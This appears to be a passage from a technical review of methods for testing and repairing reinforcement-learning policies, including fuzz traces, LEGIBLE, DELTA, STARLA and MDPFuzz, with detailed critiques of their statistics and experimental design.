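The comparison also adds up all rewards equally, whereas the agents were trained to maximise rewards discounted with γ = 0.9. Suppose an agent can either earn 5 points a step for 20 steps and then lose 25 points by dying on the next step, or earn 4 points a step for 300 steps. The discounted values are about 40.9 and 40.0, so the training objective slightly favours dying, although the undiscounted totals are 75 and 1,200. An agent that chose to die would score far below the fuzz traces because of the discount factor rather than a failure to learn.

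Selecting traces for high reward can create a further bias. If 50 candidates all average 600 points and luck shifts each run with a standard deviation of 50, the best of the 50 will typically score about 710, but it will still average 600 when replayed. Both comparisons in the 2022 paper avoid this bias because they replay the traces instead of reusing the scores from the evolutionary search. Luck in the prefix cancels out because both totals include it. Skipping the fresh replays would save computing time but could reintroduce the bias.

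Even when the gap is reliable, agents with the same average reward can behave very differently. In the earlier example, the policy earned 380 points after the handover, compared with 500 for the trace. One agent might earn 380 in every run because it is a little slow. Another might earn 500 in three runs out of four, then die almost immediately in the fourth with 20 points. Both average 380, but only the second has a safety problem. Reporting the spread of results, or just the worst tenth, would distinguish them.

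Tappler and colleagues report only averages for these comparisons, and ten traces per prefix length are too few to estimate the gap precisely. If the gap varied between traces with a standard deviation of 200 points, the 95% confidence interval around an average gap of 120 would run from about −23 to 263, so the policy might be ahead. Running the policy 100 times from each state instead of ten would hardly narrow the interval if most of the variation is between states. The tester would need more traces, preferably from several independent searches, because all the fuzz traces in one set descend from the same reference trace.

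### References that can react

Some of these problems disappear if the benchmark, like the agent, can respond to what happens. In 2022, Tappler and colleagues suggested evolving whole policies instead of action sequences. Later work has found ways to get a reactive benchmark with less computation.

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, compared each policy with a corrected version of itself. Their method, LEGIBLE, extracts simple rules from the policy's behaviour, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" in a Pac-Man game. It then extends each rule to similar situations, here walls to the east, south and west, and makes the policy obey the extended rules. If the reward rises, the policy had learned something useful in one situation but failed to apply it in others. This comparison therefore explains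 the gap in reward as well as measuring it, unlike a comparison with a fuzz trace.

The statistics are also more careful than in 2022. Tappler and colleagues used five trained policies per environment and ran 250 episodes for each comparison in Pac-Man and 100 in driving simulations. They counted a weakness only if the improvement was significant at the 5% level. Between 8% and 16% of the rule sets passed this test in six Pac-Man levels, and between 5% and 16% in five driving environments. When actions were forced or blocked at random, at most 2% of attempts passed in Pac-Man and at most 9% in driving.

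The lowest of these figures, 5% in the basic highway environment, is not convincing. It means that four or five of about 91 rule sets passed. If none of the rule sets had any effect, two to five would still be expected to pass by chance, depending on how the test was set up. All the rule sets for a policy also share one baseline measurement, so a baseline that was low by chance would make many of them look helpful at once.

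Another reactive reference is a second policy trained for the purpose. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, first search for an agent's safety failures and record everything the agent does. Their tool, DELTA, trains a "challenger" policy on these recordings alone. It then starts both policies from the same state and reports a fault if the challenger earns more reward. In two hours of testing per environment, it reported about 2,500 such faults on average.

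Most of these faults may be trivial. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed pendulum up to a target height and loses a point per step, the challenger was no better than the agent overall, averaging −84.2 to the agent's −81.3. Yet DELTA reported 5,450 faults there, more than in any other environment. Two equally good policies will each do better from some starting states, and because the experiments set no minimum margin, finishing a single step sooner was enough to count as a fault. He and colleagues include an adjustable threshold for the margin, and a tester who wants to find substantial faults should set it above zero.

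For environments with random events, DELTA runs both policies five times from each start and applies a statistical test to the ten rewards. In a one-legged hopping task with random wind, it reported about 88 faults, compared with about 1,740 in the same task without wind. DELTA can try fewer starts because each takes five times as many runs, but that alone would only reduce the count to around 350 if faults were equally common. The stricter criterion probably explains much of the remaining drop, though the two experiments also tested different agents. Some of the 88 will be false alarms, since the test wrongly reports a fault for nearly 5% of starts where the policies are equally good.

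### Training on the fuzz traces

Fuzz traces are an awkward benchmark because they are selected for high reward or found by restarting the game thousands of times. The same features can make them good training material, since learning from such examples does not disadvantage an agent. In 2024, Tappler and colleagues used fuzz traces for training on the first four levels of *Super Mario Bros.* and on four gridworlds.

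The researchers evolved 100 traces per generation for 50 generations, or 5,000 runs per level, and kept every trace that finished the level instead of only the best one in each generation. They then trained the agent in two stages with an existing algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations. In the first stage, the network learned from the traces for 200,000 updates without playing, and an extra term in the training objective pushed it to value the demonstrated action above the alternatives. In the second stage, the agent played 15,000 episodes, and half the examples in each update still came from the traces. The ordinary agents used for comparison played 20,000 episodes, so both methods used the same total number of runs.

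The fuzz traces made little difference on levels 1 and 4, which have few obstacles. On levels 2 and 3, the ordinary agents hardly progressed, while the agents trained on fuzz traces learned to play successfully. These levels require tight manoeuvres between pits and obstacles, which are hard to discover by trial and error. The result held over five training runs per method.

One of the researchers also played each level successfully 50 times to provide human demonstrations. Agents trained on these did slightly better than those trained on the fuzz traces on levels 1, 2 and 4 and learned faster on level 3, though their progress was less steady. The fuzz traces were therefore nearly as useful as the human demonstrations, and nobody had to play the game to produce them. Evolving them took between 50 minutes and two hours per level. On level 2, the whole process took about 23 hours, compared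 with 54 for ordinary training, partly because the ordinary agents could get stuck behind obstacles.

In the gridworlds, ordinary training failed on the two tasks that require several steps in the right order, but the agents that started from fuzz traces learned both. In one of these tasks, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box. A search doesn't need rewards for intermediate steps if it already has a complete solution to copy and vary.

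### Repairing a policy

The same paper uses fuzz traces to repair policies that fail safety tests. The method collects every fuzz-trace step close to a failed test. In Mario, "close" means within the horizontal distance the character covers during one test. The method then retrains the network on a mixture of these steps and recordings of the policy's own play. The share of fuzz-trace steps rises gradually from zero to half, so that the policy doesn't change too abruptly. The policy then plays 5,000 more episodes and is tested again. If it still fails, it goes through a second round of repair.

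Tappler and colleagues compared two rounds of repair with training the same policy for another 15,000 episodes, as many runs as the repair and fuzzing used together. On level 3, the longer training improved neither reward nor safety. On level 4, it could make the policy less safe, despite the penalty for dying.

Repair worked better, but sometimes took more than one round. On level 4, the first round fixed most of the failing tests but made others fail, so the policy became less safe overall. The second round fixed most of the failures, although one test still failed in three of the five runs. The five runs for each level started from a single policy, so they show how much the repair process varies, but not how well it would work on other policies.

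The paper reports that repair cut the proportion of failing tests from 0.16 to 0.0062 in a gridworld with three rooms and lava. The 0.16 is probably a misprint for 0.016, because the scale of the accompanying bar chart ends at about 0.03. Repair would then have reduced failures by about 60% instead of 96%, which is still useful. The repaired policy also reached the goal in fewer steps.

### Whether passing the tests shows general improvement

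The tests and the repair data in these experiments come from the same reference trace, and the repair uses only the parts of the fuzz traces nearest to the failed tests. A policy can therefore pass the tests by learning to handle only those places. The level 3 policies described earlier, which kept dying at an untested point, are an example.

There is some evidence of broader improvement. After the second round on level 3, the policy earned more reward over the whole level than the agents trained from scratch on fuzz traces. Tests not used in the repair would provide better evidence. For example, the tester could run the depth-first search again with the actions in a different order and set the resulting tests aside until the repair is finished.

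Two studies from 2026 checked other repair methods in this way. He and colleagues retrained their agents on runs in which the challenger had done better. They then retested the agents on the known safety failures and searched for new ones for two hours.

| Environment | Failures found before repair | Known failures left after repair | Failures found by a fresh search after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
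| CartPole | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 167 | 0 | 37 |
| Acrobot | 1,184 | 118 | 265 |
| Hopper | 154 | 40 | 106 |
| Walker2D | 252 | 6 | 105 |

In every environment, the fresh search found fewer failures than the original one, so the repairs helped beyond the known cases. But except in CartPole, counting only the known failures would overstate the improvement. In Walker2D, a two-legged walking task, repair removed 98% of the known failures, but the fresh search found only 58% fewer failures than the original. In Hopper, the reductions were 74% and 31%.

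Both searches used CureFuzz, so they may have missed the same kinds of failure. Kang and colleagues tested for this by repairing a two-legged robot with the crashes from one search program and then testing it with the others. After a repair based on crashes from QDFuzz, which looks for varied failures, QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes than before, but MDPFuzz found 31% more and random testing found 15% more. Only the repair based on SeqDivFuzz crashes reduced the count for all six programs, by 2% to 80%.

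Kang and colleagues also ran the repaired robots from 1,000 random starts that they had set aside. The original robot failed on about 16 of them. After the QDFuzz repair, it failed on about 19, including about 15 on which it had previously succeeded. A tester who repeated only the original failures would have seen about 12 of them pass and missed the 15 or so new failures.

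## Breeding episodes likely to fail: STARLA

Zolfagharian and colleagues introduced STARLA in 2022 and published its final form in 2023. Unlike the search behind the Mario fuzz traces, it starts from recordings of the policy under test. It cuts the recordings apart, joins the pieces into new episodes that look likely to end in failure, and replays the most promising ones in the simulator.

Each candidate is a whole episode, stored as a list of state-action pairs. The first population contains 1,500 episodes that the policy generated from random starting states, and the search runs for up to ten generations.

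Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the method on two deep Q-networks. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes the cart left or right and earns one point per step for up to 200 steps. The episode ends early if the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of its track. Only leaving the track counts as a fault, because it could cause damage. In Mountain Car, the agent tries to reach the top of the right-hand hill, and crossing the left border counts as a fault.

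### Three scores

STARLA gives every episode e three fitness scores and tries to make each as low as possible:

- f₁(e) = the total reward of the episode
- f₂(e) = 1 − the predicted probability that the episode contains a fault
- f₃(e) = the average, over all steps, of the probability of the chosen action minus that of the next most likely action

Each score is meant to help find episodes that the others miss. Unsafe driving can earn a high reward, so f₁ may miss a dangerous episode that f₂ still detects. The certainty score f₃ is used to find episodes in which the agent nearly chose a different action, since a small change to the situation might make it do so. Suppose an episode has two steps, and the two actions have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 in the first step and 0.52 and 0.48 in the second. The margins are 0.80 and 0.04, so f₃, their average, is 0.42. A deep Q-network outputs action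 values (estimates of future reward) instead of probabilities, so the tester has to convert them first.

In Cart-Pole, low reward does not reliably indicate the faults STARLA looks for. An episode in which the pole drops after 30 steps gets a better f₁ than one in which the cart leaves the track at step 150, although only the longer episode contains a fault.

### Grouping states by action values

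The fault probability in f₂ comes from a random forest, a set of decision trees that each classify the episode and then vote. Its input is a list of ones and zeros that records which kinds of state occur in the episode, regardless of their order. Raw states would be useless for this, since the Cart-Pole data contain about 250,000 of them and few ever recur exactly. STARLA therefore puts two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group if, for every action a,

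⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉,

where Q(s, a) is the agent's value for action a in state s, d is the bucket width, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. With d = 1, three Cart-Pole states might look like this:

| State | Value of left | Value of right | Rounded values | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.3 | 12.8 | 13, 13 | right |
| B | 12.9 | 12.1 | 13, 13 | left |
| C | 12.3 | 13.2 | 13, 14 | right |

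A and B share a group, even though the agent pushes the cart in opposite directions in these two states. C differs from A by only 0.4 in one value but is in another group. Zolfagharian and colleagues state that the agent selects the same action in all states of a group. This is true when the values have to be exactly equal, but it is not guaranteed when they are rounded.

The best bucket width depends on the task. For Cart-Pole, the forest learned from 2,111 episodes, of which 733 contained faults:

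| Bucket width d | Number of groups | Accuracy of the forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 146,840 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| 10 | 48 | 79% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% |

With the narrowest buckets, the forest did no better than it would have by always predicting "no fault", which would be right about 65% of the time. In Mountain Car, accuracy reached 99% for widths from 0.5 to 1,000, and Zolfagharian and colleagues chose 500, which gave 93 groups.

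The forest's high accuracy is less impressive because the forest classifies whole episodes, including their endings, so it mostly has to recognise failures that have already happened. Recall equals accuracy in every row of the results, which suggests that the published precision and recall are averages over faulty and fault-free episodes. If so, they don't show what share of the faults the forest detects.

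The Mountain Car results also raise doubts about the action values. With d = 10,000, the states still fell into nine groups. Three actions whose values each rounded to at most two different numbers could produce only eight groups, so the values of at least one action must have spanned more than 10,000. Yet an episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the agent loses one point per step. Either the training used a different reward scale from the one in the paper, or the network's estimates were badly wrong. If the estimates were wrong, there is little reason to expect states in the same group to lead to similar rewards.

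Some of the forest's examples come from the agent's own training, which supplies extra failures. STARLA favours late training episodes by drawing the i-th one with probability proportional to i. If training lasted 1,000 episodes, about three quarters of the draws would come from the second half. Still, the finished agent may no longer fail where it failed during training, which would make some of the failure labels outdated. Xu and colleagues later identified such labels as a flaw in earlier evaluations.

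Zolfagharian and colleagues describe STARLA as "data-box" testing, which needs the training data but no access to the agent's internals. This seems to conflict with how STARLA works, since it reads the agent's value for every action in every state. Lin and colleagues classify it as white-box, meaning it needs full access, and He and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs the model's internals and applies only to deep Q-learning agents.

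### Keeping the best on each score

With three scores, it isn't obvious which episodes should survive. STARLA uses the Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm (MOSA), a selection method from software testing. Suppose a Cart-Pole population contains these five episodes:

| Episode | f₁ (reward) | f₂ (1 − fault probability) | f₃ (certainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Q | 150 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
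| R | 140 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| S | 90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| T | 100 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

S beats T on all three scores, so it ranks above T. No episode beats S on all three, so an ordinary multi-objective algorithm would rank S equal with P, Q and R as a reasonable compromise. MOSA gives first rank only to the best episode on each score, here P, Q and R, and then sorts the rest in the ordinary way. This suits a search for episodes that do extremely well on one score, where balanced episodes aren't useful.

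MOSA also archives every episode that passes the threshold for at least one score. The Cart-Pole thresholds were a reward of 70, a fault probability of 95% and a certainty of 0.04. P, Q and R would each enter the archive, although the forest's fault probability is only 50% for P and 40% for R.

### Joining two recordings

To cross two episodes, STARLA picks a parent by tournament and chooses a random step in it. It then searches the population for an episode with a state in the same group as the state at that step, and swaps the tails of the two episodes at the matching states. If it finds no match, it starts again with another parent.

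Suppose that at step 40 of one recording the cart is 0.4 units right of the centre, and at step 90 of another it is 1.1 units right. If the pole is moving in much the same way, the agent may give each action about the same value in both states, which puts them in the same group. The child follows the first recording up to step 39 and continues from step 90 of the second. In the child, the cart therefore jumps 0.7 units in a single step. A step lasts a fiftieth of a second in the standard simulator, and no push could move the cart that far in that time.

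Such jumps are a particular risk with an agent that keeps leaving the track. If it has not learned that the border matters, its action values may be similar near the border and in the middle, so the two places would fall into the same group. Zolfagharian and colleagues found that position, velocity and pole angle varied little within groups, but they checked only the groups that appeared in the rules they later extracted from the failures.

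The published pseudocode is also unreliable. One line of the 2022 version attaches the wrong half of an episode to a child. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, corrected that line, but the new version still cuts both episodes at the same step number. In the example above, it would cut the second episode at step 40 instead of step 90, where the states match. The equations in both texts cut each episode at its own matching state, so anyone who reimplements STARLA should follow the equations.

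Crossover needs no simulation, so STARLA can produce thousands of children with almost no computation. Mutation does need simulation, because STARLA changes one state in an episode, for example by shifting the cart slightly, and then runs the policy to see what happens next. With camera images, it might change the brightness or add black specks to imitate dust on the lens. STARLA mutates an episode of V steps with probability 1/V, which kept the average number of mutants to 128 per search in Cart-Pole and 139 in Mountain Car.

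### Replaying the result

STARLA replays the archived episodes after the search because a spliced episode may describe a run that cannot happen. It starts the simulator in the episode's first state, lets the policy act, and compares each action with the stored one. If they differ, it shows the policy the stored state in place of the real one. If the policy then chooses the stored action, the run continues. Otherwise, STARLA discards the episode. A replay counts as a fault only if the simulator reaches an unsafe state.

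Suppose the cart is close to the right border with its pole almost upright, a state in which the policy would push left. The stored action is a push to the right, taken from a state in which the pole leaned right. STARLA gives the policy that state instead of the real one, so the policy pushes right to balance the pole, and the cart leaves the track. If the policy had received the real state, the cart might have stayed on the track.

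Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that the replacement is justified because real sensors are imperfect, the stored states did occur in the simulator, and they closely resemble the states they replace. Where the policy deviated, 94% of the state pairs in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car had a cosine distance below 0.25.

Cosine distance is a weak measure of resemblance here. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it depends on their direction and ignores their size. Doubling every number in a state gives a distance of zero, even if that moves the cart from 1 unit off centre to 2. Large numbers also drown out small ones. The examples below use unscaled state variables:

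| Environment | Real state | Stored state | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | position 2.0, velocity 0.5, pole angle 0.1, angular velocity 0.2 | the same, but with pole angle −0.1 | 0.005 |
| Mountain Car | position −0.3, velocity 0.05 | position −1.1, velocity −0.05 | 0.02 |

In the Cart-Pole pair, the pole leans almost 6 degrees to the right in one state and 6 degrees to the left in the other. In the Mountain Car pair, one car climbs towards the goal while the other rolls towards the left border (position −1.2). Both pairs fall far below the limit of 0.25. The 94% and 99% are therefore compatible with replacements that reverse what the agent should do. A more useful check would report the error in each variable separately, in units such as degrees.

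### The policy's failure or the observation's

If a replay needs no replacements, the policy has based every decision on true observations, and any fault is evidence about the policy itself. With replacements, the test measures how well the policy handles false observations. That is also useful to know, but sensor errors normally occur at random, whereas STARLA introduces an error exactly when the policy departs from a script chosen because it seemed likely to end in failure. This is close to an adversarial attack, in which someone manipulates an agent's observations to make it fail. Zolfagharian and colleagues themselves object that such attacks create unrealistic episodes and test robustness instead of ordinary safety.

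In these two environments the problem probably affects nearly every new failure that crossover produced. The standard Cart-Pole and Mountain Car simulators are deterministic once an episode has started, and so were the policies. A child that begins with part of recording A and ends with part of recording B starts exactly where A started, so its replay repeats A if the policy receives only real states. The replay can reach a failure that A did not contain only if at least one false observation changes an action.

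Random noise in the simulator would weaken this argument. Zolfagharian and colleagues assume random environments in general, but describe no noise in these two environments. Mutants, which follow a different procedure, can account for at most about 128 of the 2,367 faults that the average Cart-Pole search found. Zolfagharian and colleagues write that deviations were not frequent, but give no count, and a single replacement at the wrong moment can send the cart off the track.

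Reporting the number of replacements with each failure would make the results much easier to interpret. Testers could also run the policy from random starts with observation errors of the same size and frequency. If those runs failed as often as STARLA's replays, the errors would explain the failures and breeding would have added nothing.

### More faults than random testing

Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing at an equal number of executed episodes, which they counted in two ways. The first excludes STARLA's 1,500 starting episodes, which the agent's developer might supply, for example, and the faults in them. The second includes both these episodes and their faults. STARLA's figures are averages over 20 searches.

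| Environment | Starting episodes | Budget | Faulty episodes, random | Faulty episodes, STARLA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | free | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 | 32% |
| Mountain Car | free | 2,948 | 390 | 466 | 19% |
| Cart-Pole | charged | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | charged | 4,448 | 591 | 657 | 11% |

All four differences were statistically significant. The charged budgets mainly add the same 1,500 random episodes to both sides, so they are not separate evidence. STARLA's lead shrinks only slightly, from 578 to 570 faulty episodes in Cart-Pole and from 76 to 66 in Mountain Car, but it becomes a smaller share of the total.

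Random testing of the Cart-Pole agent produced a fault in 33% of runs, and STARLA raised this to 44%. In Mountain Car the rate rose from 13% to 16%. These gains are moderate, and STARLA had the benefit of false observations, which random testing did not. Most of the episodes that STARLA selected for replay also produced no confirmed fault. It replayed 2,809 episodes after an average Mountain Car search, and even if every confirmed fault came from these replays, only about one in six succeeded. The forest's 99% accuracy on real recordings evidently did not carry over to the search's output, partly because splices can be impossible to replay and episodes can enter the archive on low reward or low certainty alone.

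The Cart-Pole agent was also unusually weak. It trained for only 50,000 steps and kept the pole up for an average of 124 of the 200 steps. Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that its reward did not specifically discourage leaving the track, since the episode ended just as it did when the pole fell. The agent therefore had no reason to prefer one ending to the other, although the testers counted only leaving the track as a fault. The researchers expect far fewer faults in real systems, where faults would normally be penalized.

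Lin and colleagues tested a much stronger Cart-Pole agent, which failed only 226 of 100,000 random tests even though they also counted a fallen pole as a failure. At that rate, STARLA's 1,500 starting episodes would contain three or four failures. The forest would have to learn almost entirely from old training episodes, whose labels may be out of date, and crossover would have very few failing endings to copy. The comparison by Kang and colleagues used relatively robust agents but did not include STARLA, so STARLA's advantage on a well-trained agent remains unknown.

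Counting episodes also leaves out the computing time of the search. An average run of STARLA took 89 minutes for Cart-Pole and 65 for Mountain Car. Kang and colleagues ran about 627,000 random tests of a Mountain Car agent in 12 hours, which is roughly 57,000 in 65 minutes. At a fault rate of 13%, that would give more than 7,000 faulty episodes, compared with STARLA's 466. This is a rough comparison because the computers and agents differed. But Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing may do better where simulation is fast. They designed STARLA for slow simulators, where each saved episode matters, but did not test it on one.

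### Many failures, perhaps few faults

The 2,367 faulty episodes may reflect fewer distinct faults. If the agent always pushes the cart right when the pole leans right, even at the right-hand end of the track, this defect can cause thousands of failures from slightly different starts. Crossover makes repetition more likely because every child inherits its stored ending from a parent. If one recording ends with the cart leaving the track, STARLA can attach that ending to hundreds of other beginnings. The fitness scores don't prevent this because, unlike quality-diversity methods, they don't reward finding new kinds of failure.

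Zolfagharian and colleagues looked for patterns in the failures by training decision trees on equal numbers of faulty episodes from STARLA and fault-free episodes from random runs. Each path through a tree gives a readable rule. In Cart-Pole, for example, one rule is that an episode is faulty if it contains states from groups 12 and 23 but none from group 5. To interpret the rule, they looked up the typical positions, speeds and angles in each group. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is close to the right border and the pole leans strongly to the right. In group 5, the cart is also on the right but farther from the border, and the pole leans only a little, so the agent still has room to recover.

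The agent in this situation could let the pole fall, which is not a fault by Zolfagharian and colleagues' definition, although they say it has no choice but to push right and cross the border. The rule shows a developer where the agent's training conflicts with the safety requirement, and a penalty for leaving the track would be an obvious remedy to try.

The rules were very accurate on the data that produced them:

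| Environment | Median precision | Median recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 98.75% | 98.9% |
| Mountain Car | 96.25% | 93% |

Precision is the share of flagged episodes that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty episodes that the rules flag. Half of the episodes in this data set were faulty, so precision would be lower in practice, where faults are rarer. If faults make up 13% of episodes, as in random testing of the Mountain Car agent, the same error rates give a precision of about 80%. For an agent that fails once in a thousand episodes, even the Cart-Pole rules would have a precision of only about 7%.

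The two halves of the data also came from different sources, so a tree might learn to tell STARLA's episodes from random ones instead of what causes failure. Testing the rules on faulty episodes from random runs would rule this out, and plenty were available, since a third of the Cart-Pole runs failed.

*SMARLA* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, uses the same grouping of states to predict safety violations from an agent's action values while the agent is running. Because it monitors runs as they happen, it needs neither spliced episodes nor false observations.

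## Mutating starting states and measuring coverage: MDPFuzz

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) changes only the starting state and then lets the policy act undisturbed. Every later state follows from the policy's actions and the simulator's rules, so a cart can't jump sideways halfway through a run. STARLA, by contrast, has to show the policy false observations because it edits the middle of an episode.

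MDPFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it many slightly altered inputs. It has access to the states and rewards of each run but not the policy's internals.

Pang and colleagues also forced the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of 1,000 simulated drives, each 100 frames long. Forcing one frame never caused a collision, forcing 10% of the frames caused one in 2.3% of drives, and forcing half of them caused one in 11.5%. The driving policy usually recovers from a strange decision, so MDPFuzz counts as failures only outcomes such as collisions and falls, which Pang and colleagues call crashes.

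### Checking the start

A mutated start can still be impossible or hopeless. Two cars might overlap, or a plane might begin so close to another that no manoeuvre can separate them. The checks differ between environments:

- In CARLA, MDPFuzz changes the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, and the simulator rejects abnormal arrangements. The tested car starts at rest and the other vehicles won't cause a crash, so stopping always avoids one.
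- In BipedalWalker, it changes the order of the obstacles. The ground is flat for the first 20 frames and between any two hurdles, which leaves the robot room to recover.
- In Coop Navi, the three agents start apart and at rest.
- In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, no plane may fly faster than 1,100 feet per second.

The CARLA rule makes every test solvable, but a car that never moved would pass them all because the oracle checks only for collisions. The speed limit in ACAS Xu is a weaker safeguard because it keeps the planes realistic but doesn't ensure that they have room to turn. Pang and colleagues separately assure readers that an escape exists from every start they use, and the claim that those tests are solvable depends on that assurance.

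### The search loop

MDPFuzz first spends two hours running the policy from random starts. It stores these starts as seeds, together with the reward each one produced. It also shifts each seed slightly, runs the policy again and calculates a sensitivity:

sensitivity = |r − r′| / ‖Δs‖,

where r and r′ are the rewards before and after the shift, and ‖Δs‖ is the size of the shift. If moving a car half a metre lowers the reward from 100 to 80, the sensitivity is 40 points per metre. If the same move lowers it only to 98, the sensitivity is 4.

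The main search then repeats these steps for 12 hours:

1. Choose a seed with probability proportional to its sensitivity. The first car above is ten times as likely to be chosen as the second.
2. Make a small random change to it.
3. Run the policy from the mutated start.
4. If the run ends in a crash, add the start to the list of failures.
5. Otherwise, keep the mutant as a new seed if it earned less reward than its parent or produced an unfamiliar sequence of states.

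MDPFuzz does not use crossover, so each mutant has a single parent. A starting state that leads to a crash does not become a seed, but MDPFuzz can continue to mutate that state's parent and find other crashes nearby. Each mutant it keeps requires one more run to measure the new seed's sensitivity.

### What a drop in reward means

Step 5 compares the same policy from two different starting states, whereas the comparisons with fuzz traces and challenger policies kept the situation fixed and changed what controlled the agent.

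Suppose a driving policy earns 500 points from a seed and 420 from its mutant. If the mutant starts farther from the destination, a perfect driver might also earn only 420. If another controller earned 480 from the mutated start, the policy must have missed at least 60 points. MDPFuzz uses the drop only to decide where to search next, without running another controller for comparison, and the oracle decides whether the policy failed. Over several generations, the rewards might fall from 500 to 420, then 350, then 270, before a mutant finally crashes.

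This works only if reward falls as the policy gets closer to failure. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so a mutant that succeeds can't earn less than a parent that succeeded. MDPFuzz can then keep such a mutant only because its states are unfamiliar.

### Estimating how familiar a run is

MDPFuzz measures how familiar a new run is by building a statistical model of the earlier runs and calculating how likely the new run is under that model. Pang and colleagues found that this took 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of earlier runs. Comparing a new run with every stored one took them 54 seconds with 1,000 stored runs and 157 seconds with 3,000.

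The calculation assumes that each state depends only on the one before it. The likelihood of a sequence s₀, s₁, …, s_M is then

p(s₀) × [p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀)] × [p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁)] × … × [p(s_{M−1}, s_M) / p(s_{M−1})].

Each ratio is the probability of the next state given the present one, so the model only has to estimate how common single states and pairs of consecutive states are.

Suppose a car can be in the centre of its lane (C) or at the edge (E). In the runs so far, 90% of states are C and 10% are E. Among pairs of consecutive states, 85% are CC, and CE, EC and EE each make up 5%.

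| Run | Calculation | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| C C C C | 0.90 × (0.85/0.90)³ | 0.76 |
| C E C E | 0.90 × (0.05/0.90) × (0.05/0.10) × (0.05/0.90) | 0.0014 |

MDPFuzz treats a run as unfamiliar if its likelihood is below a threshold τ, which Pang and colleagues set to 0.01. The weaving drive is unfamiliar, unlike the steady one, so its starting state becomes a seed even if its reward didn't fall.

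MDPFuzz then updates the model with the unfamiliar run. If the new run gets a weight of 10% and the old frequencies 90%, the likelihood of C E C E rises from 0.0014 to 0.008. A second weaving run raises it to 0.020. A third such run would no longer count as unfamiliar, and MDPFuzz would keep it only if its reward fell.

Real states are lists of continuous numbers, so MDPFuzz can't count how often each one occurs. It instead uses Gaussian mixture models, which describe a cloud of points as a sum of bell-shaped curves, each with its own centre, spread and weight. One mixture of ten curves models single states, and another models pairs of states. After an unfamiliar run, MDPFuzz updates the running averages from which it calculates the curves, giving each new observation a weight γ of 0.01.

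With continuous states, the mixtures produce probability densities, which can be greater than 1. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a peak density of about 4. A fixed threshold is therefore hard to interpret, because the formula multiplies one ratio for every step. If each ratio is 0.9, a run of 100 steps scores about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it scores about 14,000. The score also depends on the units, since recording a position in centimetres instead of metres divides each ratio by 100. A familiar run could then be classed as unfamiliar even though the car moved in the same way.

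### The original results

Pang and colleagues tested five models. Three were trained by reinforcement learning, one driving model by imitating an expert, and the aircraft system on labelled examples. The table gives averages over three 12-hour searches.

| Model | Mutated starts | Crashes | Crashes per mutated start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,477 | 162 | 4.7% |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 3,167 | 88 | 2.8% |
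| BipedalWalker | 6,602 | 124 | 1.9% |
| ACAS Xu | 161,543 | 136 | 0.08% |
| Coop Navi | 531,200 | 81 | 0.015% |

MDPFuzz found at least 80 crashes on average for every model, but the evaluation did not include random testing, so the table doesn't show how many of these crashes needed a guided search. Few of the BipedalWalker crashes may have needed one. When Kang and colleagues tested a public BipedalWalker agent trained with the same algorithm, 1.8% of random starts led to a crash, almost the same rate as for MDPFuzz's mutants. The comparison is rough because the two experiments generated their starts differently.

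Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with a version that kept mutants only if they had lower reward. The full version found more crashes in every case. In ACAS Xu, the two versions had similar crash counts for the first four hours. Then the reward-only version ran out of seeds and stopped, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours. Running out of seeds is puzzling, because the published algorithm never removes one.

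They also used the crashes to repair the ACAS Xu networks. They labelled the crash sequences by hand with actions that would have avoided the collision, then retrained the networks on these and an equal number of frames from random runs. A new 12-hour search found 29 crashes, down from 139 before the repair. The average reward over 3,000 random starts was almost unchanged, at 30.73 before and 30.74 after.

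Hand labelling is harder for a walking robot, which has to set several joint movements at every step. Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to retrain their BipedalWalker agent on the crashes MDPFuzz had found. When they ran MDPFuzz again, it found only 20% fewer crashes. The failure rate on the 1,000 random starts they had set aside fell from 1.6% to 1.3%. Most other search programs also found fewer crashes after the retraining, but SeqDivFuzz found 105, up from 85.

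### Reproducing the experiments

The original comparison suggested that MDPFuzz was effective because it looked for unfamiliar runs. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) checked this in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, first by running the original code with and without corrections, then by reimplementing the method from its published description.

The original MDPFuzz code had several faults. In Coop Navi, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The stored state changed as the agents moved, so the seeds became the final states of earlier runs, in which agents had already collided or reached their landmarks. The program also calculated shifted starting states for the sensitivity measurement but never used them. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of mutations changed nothing.

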